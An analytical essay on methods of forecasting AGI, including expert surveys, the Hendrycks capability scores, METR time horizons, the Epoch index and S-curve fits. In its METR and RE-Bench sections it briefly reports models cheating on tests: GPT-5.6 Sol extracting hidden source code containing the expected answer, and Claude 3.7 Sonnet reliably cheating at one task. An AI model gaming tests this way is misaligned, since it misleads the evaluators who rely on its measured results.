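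The method needs no benchmark, and the threshold is 100% by definition. But f, the fraction covered, depends on the size of the unsolved part, which nobody knows. If Newman is right that people discover the parts of a problem gradually, respondents will tend to overestimate f, and the forecast date will be too early.

Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to researchers he met at conferences and talks. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which covers translation, summarising and similar work with text. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which solve problems such as timetabling, had passed human ability 20 years earlier.

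Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it 20 years before. Otherwise, they could have picked out the areas that had since done well. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct for the fact that he only asked people he happened to meet.

### From centuries to decades

In 2016, AI Impacts similarly asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and, of the distance to human-level ability that remained when they started, what fraction the subfield had since covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's formula to both sets of answers and counts the remaining years from 2020.

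| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Less than 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

The median of 372 years is a rough figure. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies 380 more years, eight of which had passed by 2020. If the middle respondent had said 10%, the median would have been 172 years.

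Hanson suggested that experience explained much of the difference between the surveys, since he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. The 2016 answers partly support him. Counting only researchers with that much experience raises the median from 36 years to 142, but this is still less than half of Hanson's 372, and it is based on only eight people.

### Why experienced researchers implied later dates

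Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone judged the distance correctly. Suppose a field's total achievement doubles every ten years and human level is four times the present level, and so 20 years away. A researcher who joined 20 years ago has seen the field go from 0.25 to 1, which is a fifth of the distance to 4, so the formula gives 80 years. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen 9% of a slightly shorter distance, which gives 51 years. Both estimates are too long, and the first researcher's is worse because it includes more of the slow early years.

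In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field. Four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point also reported acceleration. (AI Impacts' earlier summary, *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, says only one did, but its table lists four.) If the acceleration continues, all the dates in the table above are too late. If the 2010s were an unusual burst, the veterans' longer average may be the better guide.

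AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may think recent progress is more significant than it is. A third possibility is that people give about the same fraction regardless of how long they have been in the field. If everyone said 15%, the estimate would imply 28 more years for someone with five years' experience and 142 for someone with 25 years' experience. Counted from 2016, the actual medians were 28 years for people with less than ten years' experience and 146 for those with at least 20.

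Respondents may have ignored the time period, but their answers would also match if nearly all the progress had come in the last few years, which was plausible in 2016, soon after the deep learning boom began. The medians don't show whether there was a real burst of progress or respondents habitually gave modest-sounding percentages. Asking each person about both the last five years and the last 20 would at least make them notice the difference between the periods.

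### Which subfield decides

Respondents estimated progress in their own subfields. To combine their answers, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, even though half the subfields would still fall short at that point.

Applying other rules to Hanson's answers gives very different dates. If human-level AI needs every subfield, the date depends on the slowest one, and Husfeldt's answer puts it nearly 4,000 years away. If language were enough, Cardie's answer would put human-level AI 80 years away. AI Impacts acknowledges that a few fast subfields might produce something that people would call AGI, and that some necessary subfields may not exist yet.

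The surveys also covered different subfields. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. That survey included only machine learning researchers, most of whom had chosen a field that was doing well.

Estimates were inconsistent even within the same field. Answers from respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named a narrower area, such as robotics. The broader field should take longer, because human-level performance across machine learning should include human-level performance in its parts. The reported group sizes, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 usable answers, so the comparison deserves little weight.

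### Asking for a date instead

The 2016 survey also asked directly when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task. The median answer was 40 years, or 2056, the same date that the fractions implied. AI Impacts notes that other ways of asking gave less consistent answers. Subgroups of the same respondents implied dates from 2044 to 2162, which also makes the agreement less impressive.

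AI Impacts has since repeated the direct questions. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The dates below combine answers to differently worded questions, which is why the first is 2061 and not 2056.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | Years away |
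|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2024 date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has therefore shrunk from 69 years to 56, but Portfolio reports that the survey team still cannot fully explain it.

Respondents thought the goal was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Only eight years of that 27-year drop came from time passing, and the other 19 came from a change of opinion. The 60% drop is therefore not a measure of the distance the field covered in those eight years. Treating it as one in Hanson's formula would give another five years, or 2030.

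The sample could bias the dates in either direction. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

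People who follow AI forecasting closely give earlier dates. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that participants in the group's 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The participants chose to take part, so they are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers. Their forecasts also leave out physical tasks.

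Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already exists, while 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and may not be representative, but the second answer raises a problem for Hanson's question. Someone who expects a breakthrough can give a date for it, however uncertain, but it is hard to see what it would mean to be 40% of the way to an unknown discovery.

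Respondents who estimate a date directly can allow for acceleration and breakthroughs, which Hanson's formula leaves out. If they estimate a fraction instead, a reader can change one assumption and recalculate the date.

### A scored list of abilities

A newer approach replaces the researcher's overall impression with a list of tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to correlate in people. Each of ten domains is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

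The tests for working memory include putting nonsense words in alphabetical order. In a test of long-term storage, the system must summarise the ending of a story that the user showed it the day before. Each domain has ten points, split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other minds are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth one each.

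| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The list specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may give different scores. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores from the same table.

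The scores allow a rough check on one of Hanson's extrapolations. Cardie's estimate of 20% for language implied human-level ability around 2093, but GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing in 2025. These tests don't cover all of natural language processing, but that can hardly explain a difference of almost 70 years. The scores can't be used to check the answers about robotics, because the list leaves out physical skills.

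GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4. If the total score kept rising at the same pace as between those two models, it would reach 100% after another 3.5 years, in early 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this forecast, and say only that 100% was unlikely within a year and that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

The total hides large differences between domains, which appear when each is extrapolated separately. Reading and mathematics are finished, and at the same pace reasoning would take one more year, vision 3.6 years and working memory 7.3. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. AI Impacts' rule, which uses the median subfield, gives about three years. A rule that requires every domain to finish gives no date, because a linear extrapolation of the three unchanged scores stays flat.

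### Other weights and other lists

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted each domain equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The table shows how the total score changes, with the same test results, if three of the ten domains together count for half of it.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years from GPT-5 to 100% at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 36% | 68% | 2.4 |
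| All ten domains equal | 27% | 57% | 3.5 |
| Half for the three kinds of memory | 25% | 48% | 5.4 |

Changing which abilities are on the list can matter more. *A minimal dynamical model* notes that one standard account of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. If all 16 counted equally and GPT-5 scored nothing on those six, its total would fall from 57% to 36%.

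*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but uses five domains. Four are kinds of reasoning, which together count for half the score, and the fifth, sensory and motor ability, counts for the other half. A system with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would therefore score 50%. This weighting is reasonable for someone interested in robots, but it makes the score nearly useless for judging how near AI is to automating desk work.

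CHC theory provides some protection against a convenient choice of domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists had settled the structure in advance, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after a system fails at it. It adds that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions, which the definition does not require. It also treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines as separate choices, made later for AI. The theory's long record in people therefore does not show that a score of 57% means a system has covered more than half the distance.

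### Points and effort

Even with the right domains and weights, equal steps in the score need not take equal work. Suppose developers do the same amount of work every year. If each ten points take twice as much work as the ten before, GPT-5's remaining 43 points would take about 52 years. If each ten points take half as much, they would take about four months. Both assumptions fit the two published totals exactly.

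The domain scores give some reason to expect that some points take more effort than others. Developers raised the mathematics score from four points to ten while long-term storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues think that storage may need a new component that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience, so one invention might add many points at once. Scores also come in whole points, so a system can improve at, for example, avoiding false statements without its score rising.

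Some frameworks avoid percentages. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on the percentile of skilled adults whose performance a system matches. The levels rank systems without implying that the steps between them are equal, so they can't be used to extrapolate a rate of progress. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is measured in equal units, but Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

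### A zero inside the total

The total is an arithmetic mean of the domain scores, so strong domains can hide a weak one, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term storage, and whose "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. Multiplying the scores would not help a forecaster, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero and the measure would show no progress between them.

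In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes a similar objection to equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storage earns nine points towards AGI from the two domains, but he doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. He thinks many current systems only imitate lasting memory, by rereading long texts or looking up stored documents.

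Whether that imitation is good enough depends on the target. A system that rereads its notes has not reached the abilities of an educated adult, but notes may be enough for automated AI research. If they are, a score of zero for storage makes that target look further off than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is only at the edge of that range, so longer tasks will better test whether the missing memory matters.

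## Extrapolating a single trend to a threshold

Many forecasters pick one progress measure, extend its trend and note when it reaches a threshold, without asking how much of the distance AI has already covered. Unlike a percentage score, METR's time horizon has no maximum, so one trend line can run from the systems of 2019 to the present and beyond. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it reveals almost nothing about such systems.

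### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains its method on a web page that it updates as it tests new models, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has four steps:

1. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times and estimates the length of any task that lacks a reliable time.
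2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time the task takes a person.
4. It plots the resulting horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend line.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The curve in step 3 is logistic. If t is the time a task takes a person,

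P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives each model its own h and β. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and METR's results imply a β of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. A constant hazard rate would give 3.9 hours.

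A model can succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

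METR fits the trend line by regressing the logarithm of h on release date, so a straight line means that horizons double at regular intervals. In METR's January 2026 table, the doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

### Five doublings to a month of work

The same table gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Suppose a forecaster sets the threshold at a working month, or 167 hours:

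doublings needed = log₂(167 × 60 / 320) ≈ 5

Five doublings take about 445 days at the rate since 2024 and 980 days at the rate since 2019. The table shows how the date changes with the threshold.

| Threshold for the 50% horizon | Doublings | Date at 89 days each | Date at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | August 2026 | June 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | February 2027 | July 2028 |
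| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | June 2030 |

Raising the threshold from a month to a year makes it twelve times higher but delays the date by only ten months at the faster rate and less than two years at the slower one. This makes exponential trends attractive to anyone unsure where to put the threshold. It also means the choice between the two rates matters about as much as the choice between a month and a year.

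Requiring greater reliability delays the forecast date by more than a constant hazard rate would imply. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The gap is 3.4 doublings, whereas a constant hazard rate would give 1.6. If both horizons grow at the same rate, requiring 80% success rather than 50% adds about ten months to the date at the faster rate and 22 months at the slower one.

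The projected date also depends on the starting point. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of METR's method, still stands by the long-run trend of a doubling every six to seven months, which he says reaches 167 hours in 2030. The table gives July 2028 for a similar rate because it starts from Opus 4.5, which is above the long-run line. Starting from the newest model assumes that chance did not raise its result more than the others', while starting from the line assumes that the recent models' lead will disappear.

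None of these dates is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025), Newman complained that many readers had taken METR's study to confirm that AGI would arrive within five years. METR had predicted that AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Forecasting AGI from that prediction also requires the threshold and sufficiency premises.

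### Running out of long tasks

The most capable models now succeed at most of METR's tasks, which makes their time horizons hard to estimate. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the fitted curve for long tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model. The fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the faster rate.

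An analyst at METR then tried other defensible methods on Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours |

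Counterintuitively, a better record on easy tasks shortens the horizon in the second row. This is because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When a model does fail some, the fitted curve has to be shallower, which stretches its other end towards longer tasks. In the private-task analysis, most of the difference comes from a handful of public machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

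The values in the table span just over one doubling, so at the faster rate these choices would move the projected date for a horizon of one working month by about three and a half months. They also affect the rate itself. Errors in task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so adjusting for them lowers only the newest points and makes the recent trend less steep. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

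The 80% horizons somewhat support this suspicion. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, pointed out that the 80% series had recently been growing more slowly than the 50% series, after years in which the two rose together. A curve that was too shallow for the newest models would produce this pattern, but so would a real change in which models learned to do some long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

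On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Extending the January trend from Opus 4.5 to 8 May gives 19 hours at the faster rate and under 10 at the slower one, so the result favours the faster rate, although it is only a lower bound.

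GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was even harder to estimate. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. The scoring of cheating attempts can therefore change an extrapolation more than all the choices in the table for Opus 4.6.

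Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Gary Marcus suggests a cheaper remedy in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he observes that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks if the standard is 80% or 95% success. He is right that an 80% horizon of an hour or two is well inside the range of the tasks. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to the shape of the curve, and for Opus 4.6, other reasonable curve shapes can double it.

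In July 2026 METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the six AI models had expenditure horizons of between $0 and $3,300. In September, METR (2026) chose five tasks related to AI research for Claude Opus 5.5, including a version of the same contest. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

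### What the horizon leaves out

METR's Kwa published a list of limitations in January 2026 because he thought many people were reading too much into the results. One limitation is that the estimates are imprecise. Their confidence intervals have usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and they have become wider for recent models. Kwa says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

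He also stresses that horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If computer use improves at the same rate as software, it will reach any given horizon 16 to 19 months later than software at the faster rate, or about three years later at the slower one.

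All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require working with others. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do that person's job completely alone. METR has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data can't distinguish these two abilities. A forecaster who uses a long horizon as a threshold has to decide which one the target requires.

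Kwa also explains why nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the current task suite. He thinks an estimate would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and the method would give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

Witkin also objects that few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource, and that the group of people who set the human times is small and biased. The bias would affect a trend less than a single horizon. If METR's contractors take twice as long as the engineers at an AI company, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. A forecast about those engineers' work would then need one more doubling, or 89 to 196 days. The slope would be wrong only if the bias differed between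 short and long tasks. Kwa reports that a colleague raised this possibility because the lengths of most of the longer tasks were estimated instead of measured.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by contrast, questions whether the tasks resemble real work closely enough for the trend to mean much. It cites records from OpenAI and Google in which the research tasks AI completes are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

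### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a trend that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α that reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty:

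score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In the fitted results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. If the difficulty were 3.5, they would score 0.3% and 7%. A benchmark therefore separates models best when their capabilities are close to its difficulty. If enough models take both an easy and a hard benchmark, researchers can estimate the difference in difficulty and compare models that never took the same test.

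Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 because the units have no natural zero. Although the calculation uses no release dates, the capability of the best models rises in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Extending this line by three years gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

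Few people have any intuition about what a capability of 4.4 means, so they also convert it into a time horizon. For models that METR had tested, capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The projected horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, because the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 such weeks but nearly a year of ordinary working weeks. The gap between 11 and 17 reflects how sensitive the conversion is, since an extra 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%.

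This projection falls between the two METR extrapolations, which reach a time horizon of one working year in December 2027 and June 2030. Ho and colleagues calibrated the conversion on METR's own horizons, so the agreement adds less support than an independent estimate would.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest using data up to the start of September 2024. Over the next year, the best models were slightly more capable than forecast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared that month, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, so a small error is a good result. But one backtest over one year is weak support for a three-year projection.

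The best fit with one change in slope had capability growing by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This nearly matches the change in METR's trend around the same time. However, the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear change, but it had too little early data for a firm conclusion.

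The index, which now uses a different scale from the paper, can hide differences between abilities, just as Hendrycks and colleagues' total score can. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research would have to choose which score to extrapolate and what threshold to use, and nobody has shown which ECI score corresponds to an automated researcher.

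### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Every calculation so far assumes a constant doubling time. Each case in the table below starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and has a first doubling of about 89 days, but the later doubling times differ between cases.

| Shape of the trend | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | November 2026 | May 2027 |
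| Every doubling takes the same time | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | May 2027 | December 2028 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | April 2027 | Never |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | Never | Never |

The dates in the first four rows are only six months apart for the working-month threshold, but they differ much more for the working-year threshold. If the curve has a low enough ceiling, it reaches neither threshold. The shape of the curve therefore matters most when the threshold is far above what current systems can do.

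METR found that, for models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. It rejects S-curves because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can give very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist.

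### The plateau hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

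Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Much of this difference comes from how they measured the error. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in minutes, so a 20% error adds less than one squared minute for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, but about 750 for GPT-5. The newest few models therefore almost determine the S-curve. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

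Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much higher than four and a half hours. METR's newer tasks give GPT-5 a horizon of more than three hours, which would raise the ceiling to perhaps seven. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart. Even after a correction, its estimated horizon was 12 hours. The estimate's wide confidence interval left some doubt that the S-curve had failed, but Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in May removed that doubt within three months of the paper's date.

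Ge and colleagues place more weight on a second model, in which a language model's overall ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability. Each follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The product can look exponential for years, because one ability starts growing quickly as another levels off. But if three abilities each grow tenfold a year and no new one appears, their product grows a thousandfold a year at first, a hundredfold after the first levels off, tenfold after the second does, and not at all after the third does. On this view, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that a breakthrough as important as reasoning will arrive in time.

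This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached roughly ten hours by then on the newer tasks, so Mythos Preview had already exceeded both forecasts. The forecasts diverge only after METR's measurements became unreliable, and GPT-5.6 Sol's range of 11.3 to over 270 hours is too wide to show which is better.

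Benchmark indices provide evidence against a plateau in 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's version of the ECI had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Even an unchanged rate would contradict a plateau. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure.

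Ge and colleagues' more general claim still stands, because they called a plateau plausible and did not present their curves as rigorous forecasts. Someone could fit a new S-curve to the 2026 data and get a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. But if the fitted ceiling has to be raised with each new model, it can't show when the trend will end.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

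Kwa thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AGI could complete any task that people can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend is finite at any given date, so if AGI arrives at some definite date, horizons must outgrow any exponential before then.

A small constant change in the doubling time is enough. If the first doubling takes T days and each one after it takes a fraction r less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

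T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T/r

With T at 89 days and r at 10%, horizons become infinite after 890 days, or in May 2028 if the count starts with Opus 4.5. If r is 5%, this takes twice as long.

METR's way of measuring horizons weakens the argument's first step. METR takes its human times only from successful attempts, but skilled people also fail at long tasks. A system exactly as good as METR's contractors would fail as often as they do, so it could have a finite 50% horizon. An infinite horizon requires succeeding at least half the time at tasks of every length, which may be more than some definitions of AGI require. If the target is only to match skilled people, an exponential trend could reach it.

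The argument also does not establish when the acceleration starts. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that AI with a horizon of about six months could double the speed of AI companies' research, which would then steepen the trend. But the post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been improving models by rapidly expanding RL from a small share of their computing, and they could not keep expanding it that quickly for long.

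The doubling time fell from about 200 days to about 90. The start of the acceleration would explain this, but so would a single change in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models. The two explanations fit equally well and imply very different futures. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Kwa points out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating it.

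## Forecasts that add up the missing capabilities

Extending a trend gives a date only after someone has chosen a threshold. A gap model instead starts from the date a benchmark saturates and adds time for each capability still missing.

The best-known gap model is part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. The company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents have to carry out experiments but not choose them. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the same model.

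The method, which they called "benchmarks and gaps", has five steps:

1. Forecast when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks.
2. List what a system that saturates it would still lack.
3. Estimate how many months each gap would take to close if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace.
4. Add the months.
5. Convert the total to calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up research and for slower growth in computing power and staff from about 2028.

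### When RE-Bench saturates

METR built RE-Bench from seven tasks like those engineers at AI companies do, such as making code run faster. Each task has a continuous score, and METR's reference solution gets 1. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 by making several attempts and keeping the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would average.

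They used only five of the tasks. They dropped one because a model could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

They then fitted an S-curve to the record scores:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling, so they assumed it was 2.0, give or take 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

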